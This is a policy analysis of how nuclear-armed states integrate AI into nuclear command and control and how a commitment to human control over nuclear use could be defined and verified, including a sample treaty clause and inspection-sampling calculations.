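# Verifying a state's commitment to human control over nuclear use

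## How an order to use nuclear weapons is made, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures and networks through which a state learns of an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes the order to the crews who fire them. States have used computers in these systems since the 1950s and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). Most nuclear-armed states have declared that a human will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but none of these declarations comes with a way to check it. Other governments cannot see the software or procedures behind the promise, and from outside, a launch order that a president approved looks the same as one that a program generated. How one state could verify another's promise depends on what happens between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a missile, since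 AI can be used at nearly every step.

Officials and engineers describe a person's place in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. A human is *in the loop* if the action cannot happen until a person actively authorises it. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself but a person can stop it, as a sailor can stop a ship's automatic gun that is already firing at incoming missiles. A human is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Each label describes a single step, so all three can apply within one arsenal. For example, a state may let software sort radar returns with nobody watching and still require a person to authorise a launch. The label for a step can also change while the equipment stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from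 a Washington think tank, describes how a person who formally makes the final decision can come to trust the AI too much and merely observe what it has decided.

### The minutes available

The United States is the usual example because it publishes a good deal about its nuclear command. An intercontinental ballistic missile can reach it in less than thirty minutes, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Detecting the attack takes the first few minutes, and crews need some time at the end to launch their own missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that this leaves the President less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and decide.

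The deadline exists because of *launch on warning*, which means firing one's own missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the adversary knows, so a president who waits may lose them. US doctrine in the Cold War held that deterring a Soviet attack required the ability to retaliate in such a case. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts outside the government question whether the United States should keep the option, because the time pressure could cause an accidental launch. Without it, a president would still have the missile submarines at sea, which an attacker cannot easily find.

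Not every nuclear decision would have to be made this quickly. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders might have days or weeks in other scenarios. So the argument that only a machine is fast enough applies mainly to launch on warning. New weapons may strengthen that argument, since Cortino and Murphy expect manoeuvring hypersonic missiles such as Russia's Avangard to be harder to track and to leave less time for a decision.

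### From the sensor to the President

US satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. The current use of AI is clearest in this part of the chain. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of it.

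The next step is to judge whether the signals mean an attack. The United States relies on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes as using two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault that produces a false signal from an infrared satellite is unlikely to produce one from a radar in the same minute. Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that software already processes both kinds of data with little human help. AI could compare a new signal with records of earlier missile launches, or add intelligence about whether the adversary's forces have raised their readiness. It might raise a false alarm, but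 Long thinks the added risk is modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated process.

That may be right for recognising a missile, since there are decades of recorded launches to learn from, but there is no such record for a large nuclear attack. Two sources also give protection only while they stay independent. If one model combines the infrared and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the model affects how both are read.

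Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to make this kind of judgment on 26 September 1983, while on duty at the Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from new warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later traced the signal to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

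People who want a human to decide usually begin with Petrov's story, although it is often overstated. Petrov's job was to report, not to launch, and officers and political leaders above him would still have had to act on his report. The episode also may not count against better software, because a program that accounted for sunlight and clouds might never have raised the alarm. But Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm came from asking what the Americans would be trying to achieve with five missiles, rather than from the sensors.

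If the warning stands, the President's advisers join a conference and set out the options. According to the Department of Defense, these advisers include the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the combatant commanders. The department expects the President to hear about the diplomatic and legal implications as well as the odds of achieving the military objective. The plans are prepared beforehand, and AI has already contributed to them. The agency that analyses US satellite images uses machine learning for the first pass because there are too many images for people to review. Those images are the basis for much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional.

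For the conference, the President has a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, which staff call the Black Book. Long uses it to show how a document could gradually become a system that gives advice. The same pages could move to a tablet, which could then gain three-dimensional displays and later links to databases. Next, the device could offer information that the President seems to be looking for but has not asked for. Finally, it could recommend courses of action, with arguments for and against each. No single step looks like handing over a decision, and Long considers each one potentially reasonable. But he thinks each probably adds risk, because researchers understand little so far about how people's judgment changes when they work with advanced AI.

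Such a tool could give a president more time to decide, or less. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could get through satellite and radar data faster, leaving more of the ten minutes for thinking. At the roundtable for which Long wrote his essay, one panelist worried about losing the delay that slower human and diplomatic channels provide, which can calm a crisis. Testing the software would not show whether leaders would spend the saved minutes deliberating or the military would come to expect an answer sooner, because that depends on institutions.

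In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, wants governments to ban outright the use of AI to compose new strike options during a war, a practice that planners call adaptive targeting. Long rates AI-assisted planning of this sort among the less risky uses, but warns that options which arrive quickly can cause trouble for the people who have to choose among them. The two disagree about how much of a decision has already been made by the time the President sees the options. Kimball thinks much of it has, and that a human who picks from an algorithm's list has less control than the word "decide" suggests.

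### From the President to the crews

The President alone decides whether to use US nuclear weapons. Military advisers can counsel him, but they must then transmit and carry out his orders, according to a 2024 Congressional Research Service primer. The President's decision is the step from which US policy most clearly excludes AI. General Anthony Cotton, who until 2025 led Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs US nuclear forces, said the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping a human in the loop.

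After the President decides, he has to prove who he is, and the military turns his choice into an *emergency action message*, a coded order to the missile silos, bombers and submarines. It can travel by landline, satellite or radio. If attacks have destroyed the command posts on the ground, aircraft can take over. Long sees little risk in using AI to find a working route for the message through a damaged network, but much more in using it to reassign targets when a missile fails at launch. Software could work out which other missile can cover the same target, whether moving it would leave another target uncovered, and whether the exchange is worth making. Allowing AI to redesign the attack in this way would be at the dangerous end of his scale even if the system had to receive a presidential authorisation first, as a human operator does, because it would be carrying out a different attack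 from the one the President approved.

Checking that an order is genuine is a separate task from transmitting it, and an error in checking could matter as much as an error in the warning system. In its defence legislation for 2025, Congress named the validation of orders among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

At the end of the chain, crews receive the message, check that it is valid and perform the steps that commit the weapon. A Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines defines the reliability of this step as the probability that crews get a valid message and do everything necessary when ordered. The military wants people to be predictable here. The whole system must meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, meaning that a presidential order must always get through and that no weapon may ever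 go off by accident or without presidential authority. Removing people from the last step might help meet the "always" requirement, but it would also remove people who could notice that something is wrong.

A state could go further and let a machine stand in for the leader. The Soviet Union partly did this with Perimetr, a semi-automated command system. Once officers had activated it and certain conditions held, Perimetr would enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership. Long calls it an algorithmic form of pre-delegation, authority that a leader gives in advance for use under stated conditions. He argues that the United States could deal with the death of a president through clear succession and by delegating to commanders. Soviet leaders had no clear succession and did not trust their military enough to delegate. In this account, the appeal of automation depends on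 whom a leader fears and has little to do with how good the technology is. An insecure government today might find AI attractive for the same reason.

### What nuclear commands use AI for now

Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, gave the most direct official statement in March 2026. He told a House subcommittee, in written testimony quoted by Kimball, that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly in fields including command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". In the same remarks, he asked for AI that preserves human judgment.

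Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, including on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran. This does not contradict Correll, because his command has a great deal of data to analyse that is unconnected to launch orders. AI can be integral to that work while remaining a low priority in the nuclear chain.

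Sources disagree more sharply about whether AI is inside NC3 at all. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists described AI as already integrated into parts of NC3. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since some writers count pattern-recognition software in a radar as AI and others count it as ordinary automation. It is also hard to say exactly what belongs to NC3. By one common estimate, the American system has 250 separate parts, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them.

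Shanahan worries more about systems outside NC3. Intelligence tools, conventional weapons and general-purpose language models can all produce information that ends up in the assessments a president reads. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for an unrelated purpose, and a later nuclear briefing might draw on that summary without anyone mentioning where it came from. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Without disclosure, the President could make the decision himself and still not know that AI had shaped the information behind it, and an outside government would know even less.

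Russia and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. China did so when Xi Jinping met President Biden in November 2024, and each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting. Russia did so in a report to other governments in May 2026. But neither country publishes anything comparable to the American handbooks and congressional testimony, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which steps of either country's chain use AI. Shanahan's "no evidence" therefore carries less weight for these two states than for his own. He also thinks some other nuclear-armed states separate nuclear and conventional systems even less clearly than the United States does, so a foreign analyst who obtained a list of their military AI programs might still be unable to tell which ones play a part in nuclear decisions.

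## What states have promised, and what "human control" would have to mean

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The governments use similar phrases but promise different things. An inspector would need to examine the missile crews to verify one promise and the analysts who read radar data to verify another, while some promises are too general for an inspector to know what to examine first.

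Several of the statements come from review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where member states report on how they are keeping it. In order of date, the main ones are these:

| State | Date | Form | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | Joint working paper for the NPT review conference | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
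| United States, China | November 2024 | Affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi at a meeting | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| United States | December 2024 | Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, a statement of policy by Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| India | February 2026 | Foreign secretary's statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
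| United States | May 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Human judgment is to play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | October 2026 | Statement at the UN General Assembly | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| United States, China | November 2026 | Oral understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, as a US official described it | "any military decisions", or "major military actions" |

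The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation, so its fine distinctions may not appear in a proper translation. Section 1638 is the only entry with the force of law. It directs American officials, and other governments have no right to complain if those officials ignore it.

Two months before the joint paper, Britain had promised that "human political control" of its weapons would continue however it used AI. Pakistan has said it supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. In a white paper of November 2025, China again called for human control, this time of "all relevant weapons systems", and for human beings to take ultimate responsibility. Responsibility is a weaker promise than control, because a state can hold a human responsible afterwards for something a machine did.

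The American wording has changed since 2022. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the administration probably meant it as one. On a strict reading, though, the 2022 text requires a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the warning chain might be enough to satisfy the 2026 text. Section 1638 is narrower than either, because Congress mentioned only executing a decision, not informing it.

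India's promise also became narrower during 2026. In February its foreign secretary said that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain" under human control. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India's UN delegate said on 19 October that humans "should" make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The February wording could also cover putting forces on alert or moving warheads, while the October wording covers only use. India may not have intended any change, but without an agreed text, other governments cannot tell which version India thinks it is keeping.

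### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also said in the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

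These promises differ greatly in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while "major military actions" would leave out most of what armies do with AI. In his first version, the machine makes the decision and a human is "involved", which is nearly the reverse of what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. If "SI" means only the most advanced systems, the understanding may not cover the pattern-recognition software in an early-warning radar.

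Bessent did not apply this specifically to nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that he described the growth of nuclear arsenals as a separate subject of the talks. The understanding covers a nuclear strike by implication, since a strike is a major military action, but it does not specify which step in the chain a human must perform.

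News reports give no sign that the two governments put the rule in writing. The leaders issued a joint declaration with President Putin that repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The points listed in News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) also include UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* gives a slightly different account, which mentions a pledge of closer cooperation on AI but no rule about human control. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese and American governments each published the agreed point about nuclear use in 2024, whereas the public evidence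 of what Xi accepted in 2026 is one American official's description. That official does, however, also lead the American side in the AI dialogue with Beijing.

### What the General Assembly asked for

Governments without nuclear weapons have tried to get a firmer commitment from those that have them. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced the United Nations draft resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which became resolution 80/23. It was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

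The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

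In paragraph 1 of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. This is broader than any national pledge because it covers the whole system, whether or not the system contains AI. In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other governments, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they put these policies into practice. In paragraph 3, it calls for the development of common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as briefings, that make a state's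 conduct easier to understand but don't prove that it complies.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly came closest to asking for something others could check, since a published procedure gives an analyst more to examine than a declaration does. But each state decides what to disclose, and the Assembly did not ask for inspections. The resolution mentions verification only once, in the preamble, where it refers to using AI to help verify nuclear disarmament.

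In that preamble the Assembly also noted the Biden-Xi affirmation and the French and British promise from 2022. The United States, France and the United Kingdom thus voted against a text that quoted their own commitments with approval. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports the reasons they gave. The three governments objected that the resolution did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China, which abstained, reasoned similarly. Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. Pakistan said the text ignored AI risks outside nuclear command and overlooked how much states differ in what they disclose about it.

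The RSIS commentary suggests another reason: the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, even in a non-binding text. This fits the votes well, because the three Western governments had already accepted the principle, and the resolution's new elements were a request for published procedures and the idea that other countries have standing to ask for them.

The Assembly put the item on its agenda again for autumn 2026. By late October the First Committee was voting on nuclear drafts, including a Japanese-led resolution that 150 countries supported (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). Press coverage of the session does not show whether the committee also adopted a new text on AI in nuclear command. Governments had discussed military AI more generally in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, at what Klare describes as the first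 such meeting under UN auspices (*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

### Four things a state could promise

"Human control over nuclear weapons" can refer to four commitments, and a state could keep any one of them while breaking the others.

*Authorising use* means deciding to use nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi affirmation and India's October statement are about this decision. A state breaks the promise if a machine makes the decision.

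*Carrying out the order* covers everything between the choice and the launch, including the coded message, the crew's check that it is genuine and the turning of keys. Section 1638, the 2022 joint paper and the 2026 American report all cover this step. A state could replace every missile crew with software even if its president always made the decision in person.

*Informing the decision* covers the warning, the judgment that an attack is real, and the list of options. The three Western states have promised human involvement in this step, but the 2022 wording limits it to "critical" actions and does not specify which ones. Russia's "decisive role" may or may not include this step.

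None of the statements in the table mentions *pre-delegation*, or authority given in advance. British prime ministers practise a form of it by writing letters by hand to the commanders of missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. Those letters give the authority to a person. A leader could instead sign an order in peacetime and store it in a computer that would send it when sensors detected nuclear explosions. The government could then say that a human had made the decision when the order was signed, and most of the pledges give no clear ground for contradicting it.

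Russia has used this vagueness to argue against international rules. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association says Russia rejected other terms for the same reason, including "forms and degree of human involvement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

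Russia's objection to the word "meaningful" is right, though it is convenient for a government that votes against most resolutions on military AI, and Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no easier to define. Two inspectors could watch an officer approve a message and disagree about whether the approval was meaningful, and neither could prove the other wrong. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition is better. It defines a human in the loop as someone who must select and authorise specific targets before the weapon can engage them, so it specifies both what the person must do and what the weapon cannot do otherwise. But it was written for weapons such as missiles and drones, and does not cover a president reading a warning.

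### Four hard cases

The Soviet Perimetr system could operate after the country's leaders had been killed, but it still needed people. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), if the activated system lost contact with the leaders and its sensors registered nuclear explosions, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a hardened bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had also considered a version without the officers.

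With the officers in place, Perimetr satisfies a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, since people have to act before anything is launched. It falls short of a promise built on the American model, where the President must make the decision, because the system exists for the case in which no leader is left to decide. The officers were also making a decision of their own only if they were free to refuse; if their orders were to fire whenever the conditions held, they were passing on a decision that the leadership had made earlier and the sensors had triggered. An inspector could count the officers and examine their switches, but would learn little about whether they felt free to refuse.

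If software reports an attack with high confidence, an adviser repeats its assessment and the leader orders a launch within two minutes, the narrow promise holds because a human has authorised the strike. But the leader may have added nothing to the decision because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it against other evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task, tracking a target and responding to events shown on gauges. Some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and prompted them when to act. The aid was usually right, but the experimenters made it fail a few times while the gauges stayed correct. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students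 who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

Students in a laboratory had little to lose, and a president facing a nuclear attack would presumably pay more attention. But the president would have less to check the machine against, because the students could see the correct gauges and he would have only what his advisers told him. Adding people may not help much. In a follow-up published in 2000, the same researchers and a colleague found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training people about the bias reduced how often they followed wrong recommendations, but not how many events they missed.

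In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied the question with a task closer to military work. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A leader's knowledge of AI could therefore affect how meaningful his approval is, and no pledge could specify that.

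Even if a state promises that a human will approve the warning, that person may not have a second set of sensors to check or an independent reason to doubt it, as Petrov did in 1983.

**Strike options that AI has drafted.** In this case, an AI program drafts three strike plans during a crisis and the president chooses one. He authorises the strike and crews carry it out, so only a promise about informing the decision could apply. Even then, it is unclear what would count as a breach, because presidents have always chosen from lists that other people wrote, and military planners could review the program's work before the president saw it. Requiring a named officer to sign each option would leave a record, but an officer with ninety seconds to sign is in the same position as the leader with two minutes to approve. Kimball's proposed ban on wartime drafting would draw a clearer line, since a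 state would have to use plans that people had finished in peacetime.

Onboard computers have steered ballistic missiles since the 1950s. If "executing" a decision includes delivering the warhead, any state with ballistic missiles would already be breaching a promise to keep a human in the loop for execution. The promise therefore has to either end at launch or distinguish steering a missile from choosing its target. A missile that corrects its course towards a fixed target is doing what the order required, but one that picked a different target on the way, because the first had moved or another missile had already destroyed it, would be carrying out an attack that nobody had ordered.

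### A clause that others could check

These cases suggest some rules for drafting. The clause should name acts instead of qualities such as "meaningful", and it should deal with stored orders explicitly. It also has to end somewhere definite. A version that follows these rules might read:

> 1. No Party shall possess equipment or software that can launch or release a nuclear weapon before (a) a natural person with authority to order nuclear use has ordered that launch by a physical act, and (b) at least one natural person in the crew operating the weapon has then performed a further physical act.
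>
> 2. No equipment or software shall be able to perform, imitate or bypass either act, or to transmit a stored order without a new act by a person described in 1(a).
>
> 3. A Party may give advance authority to order nuclear use only to natural persons, and shall notify the other Parties of the offices that hold it.
>
> 4. After launch, equipment or software may guide the weapon to a target specified in the order or disable the weapon, but may not select another target.

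The most important choice in the sample clause is to begin with what equipment can do. The existing pledges concern how leaders will behave in a nuclear crisis, which nobody can observe until the crisis comes. But a state can demonstrate in peacetime that a launch console does nothing until someone turns a key. The clause also fits the meaning of "in the loop", which requires that the action be impossible without the person.

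"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as distinct from a company or an office. "Physical act" rules out a design in which the system treats silence as consent after a countdown. Paragraph 1(b) requires one crew member instead of the two that many launch procedures use, because single-seat aircraft such as the American F-35A can carry nuclear bombs. The clause does not mention artificial intelligence, because the parties would then have to agree whether the software in an old radar counts as AI, and because a simple timer that launched missiles would be just as much of a breach as a language model that did.

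Paragraph 3 would meet the most resistance, because a government that tells its rivals which offices hold authority in advance also tells them whom to kill first. The parties could drop the notification and keep the rule that only people may hold the authority. They would then be unable to tell an officer who is supposed to hold it from one who is not, and the prohibition on machines would depend on paragraph 2.

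The word "possess" in paragraph 1 is also demanding because a state that shows others how one console with a key works would still have to persuade them that it has no second route for a launch order.

Perimetr with its duty officers would comply if the officers held authority under paragraph 3, issued the order themselves and left a further act to the missile crews. But the surviving missiles were meant to launch on the rockets' signal, so a version with no crew at the silo would fail 1(b), and a version with no officers would fail paragraph 2 as well. A missile that changed targets in flight would breach paragraph 4. A leader who approves a warning in two minutes would comply fully, as would one who picks from options that a program wrote.

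### What the narrow promise leaves out

Those two lawful cases are closest to how the US military now uses AI in nuclear work, mainly to analyse data and sort images. No nuclear-armed state has announced a plan to let software authorise a strike. The sample clause would therefore forbid something governments already say they will not do, while leaving nearly all their current uses of AI in nuclear work lawful.

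Extending the clause to the information behind a decision would cover the more likely dangers, but the clause would lose the features that make it checkable. Turning a key happens at a known place and has a known result. A judgment that an attack is under way forms over several minutes from satellites, radars, intelligence reports and conversations, and some of the software that contributes to it lies outside the nuclear command system. An inspector would have to establish what the President would have believed without that software. Simpler rules are possible, such as requiring separate teams to assess infrared and radar data before anyone combines them, but a state could demonstrate that arrangement to inspectors and then abandon it in a crisis without altering any equipment.

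The narrow clause would still have some value. It would outlaw equipment that could launch nuclear weapons with no human act anywhere in the chain. With such equipment, a software fault alone could start a nuclear war. The clause would also settle the status of stored orders, which existing pledges leave open. The danger is that governments would overstate what it does. A president could truthfully say that his country had accepted binding limits on AI in nuclear weapons while relying on a warning from a model that neither he nor anyone with him understood.

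States could reduce that danger by making different kinds of commitment for different steps. They could accept a binding clause for authorising and carrying out a launch, where there are acts and equipment to examine. For warning and planning, they could publish the procedures that the General Assembly requested in paragraph 2 of its resolution, including where they use AI and which officer has to confirm its results. Other governments would have to take much of what is published on trust, but they could at least compare it with what the state's officials tell its legislature and what its forces do in exercises, and ask about any differences.

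## What verification is and how good it must be

A state that accepted a binding clause on launching nuclear weapons would still have to convince its rivals that it was complying. *Monitoring* means collecting information about what another state does. *Verification* means using that information, and any other evidence, to judge whether the state is keeping a commitment. Satellites and inspectors can do the monitoring, but political leaders make the final judgement.

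The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into more steps. Negotiators write treaty language that defines what each side should look for. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. Political leaders then evaluate whether the findings amount to a breach. If they think so, they choose a response, from a private complaint to leaving the treaty. The Congressional Research Service calls the evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the evidence is never complete and the treaty may be unclear about what counts as a violation.

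In January 1988, American officials and senators disagreed in this way over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets had declared about 650 missiles. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Senator Jesse Helms said the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought there could be up to 300 more, while the State Department and the CIA stood by the Soviet figure. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, agreed that the estimates varied but found the Soviet data "on the whole" within their range. Helms took the gap as a sign of cheating, while Nitze considered it ordinary uncertainty. A clause that names physical acts, such as turning a key, would leave politicians less to argue about than one that requires "meaningful"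 control, but they would still have to judge incomplete evidence.

States do most of their monitoring by *national technical means*, which are their own satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. These systems work from outside the other country and don't require its cooperation. States would run them for intelligence even without a treaty. *On-site inspection* takes place inside the other country, and only where a treaty provides for it. It can involve visiting teams, observers posted outside a factory or sensors left at a site.

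States have sometimes limited their promises to what they could monitor. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect by itself, and left underground testing legal. A promise of human control is harder to monitor from outside than a ban on any of these kinds of test. A satellite can photograph a silo or a command bunker, but the picture will not show whether the launch equipment inside works without a person.

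### Nitze's standard

The Carnegie Endowment (2020) credits Nitze with the definition of *effective verification* that American officials have used since, under which monitoring must reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the violation gives the cheater a strategic advantage. Officials usually apply the test to "militarily significant" violations, so a treaty can pass even if small ones go unnoticed. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the INF debate, adds that the ability to detect and respond deters the other side from cheating.

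In his 1988 testimony, Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles in their vast territory and that no verification regime could rule this out. But he argued that they could keep a hidden force large enough to matter only at great cost and risk. They would also trust it less each year, since they could no longer flight-test the missiles.

This standard is hard to apply to a promise of human control, partly because a very small violation could be significant. A few hidden missiles change little between countries with thousands of warheads, but one hidden connection that lets a computer send a valid launch order could start a war.

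The other difficulty is that a state could abandon human control quickly. Building a secret missile force takes months or years, which gives the other side a chance to notice. The *reversal time*, or how long a state needs to go from compliance to violation, could be a few minutes if the state has already written software to replace the officer who approves a launch. Rivals would then have to detect the change during a crisis, when a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

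It is also unclear how a government could respond effectively to a rival that has automated its launches. A government that discovers extra missiles can build more of its own, but it gains nothing by automating its own launches in response to a rival's automation. It could send submarines to sea or disperse its bombers, but either step might trigger a warning in the rival's software. Nitze's standard concerns a state that cheats to gain an advantage, whereas an automatic launch system might do its worst damage through an error, which could happen on the first day it was switched on.

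Other governments seem to have more time to detect a violation if the pledge forbids possessing such equipment, as the sample clause in the previous section does. Engineers would have to design the system, connect it to the launch network and test it before anyone could switch it on, so other governments could look for it from the start of that work until the next crisis. If they missed the preparations, they would have only minutes to find it.

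### The odds of catching a violation

Inspectors rarely visit every site, so the strength of an inspection scheme depends partly on sampling. Suppose a treaty covers N sites, r of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. They miss the cheating only if every site they choose is one of the N − r compliant ones. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

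1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Take 100 sites and 18 inspections a year, the number that New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side according to the Deep Cuts Commission, an international group of arms control experts. If five sites are in violation, inspectors miss all of them only when all five fall among the 82 sites they do not visit. The chance of that is 82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one. The same arithmetic gives these results for other numbers of violations:

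| Sites in violation, out of 100 | Chance of catching at least one with 18 visits | Visits needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 95 |
| 5 | 64% | 45 |
| 10 | 88% | 25 |

These odds are quite good for a limit on missile numbers, because inspectors are most likely to miss the violations that matter least. They are much worse for human control, where one violating site may be enough to defeat the pledge. Inspectors would have to visit nearly all the sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that one.

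Repeated inspections make discovery more likely if the violation stays in place. If inspectors draw a fresh sample each year, a violating site with an 18 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 63 per cent chance over five years. But if technicians can restore the approved software while the inspectors are travelling to the site, more years of inspections don't make discovery more likely.

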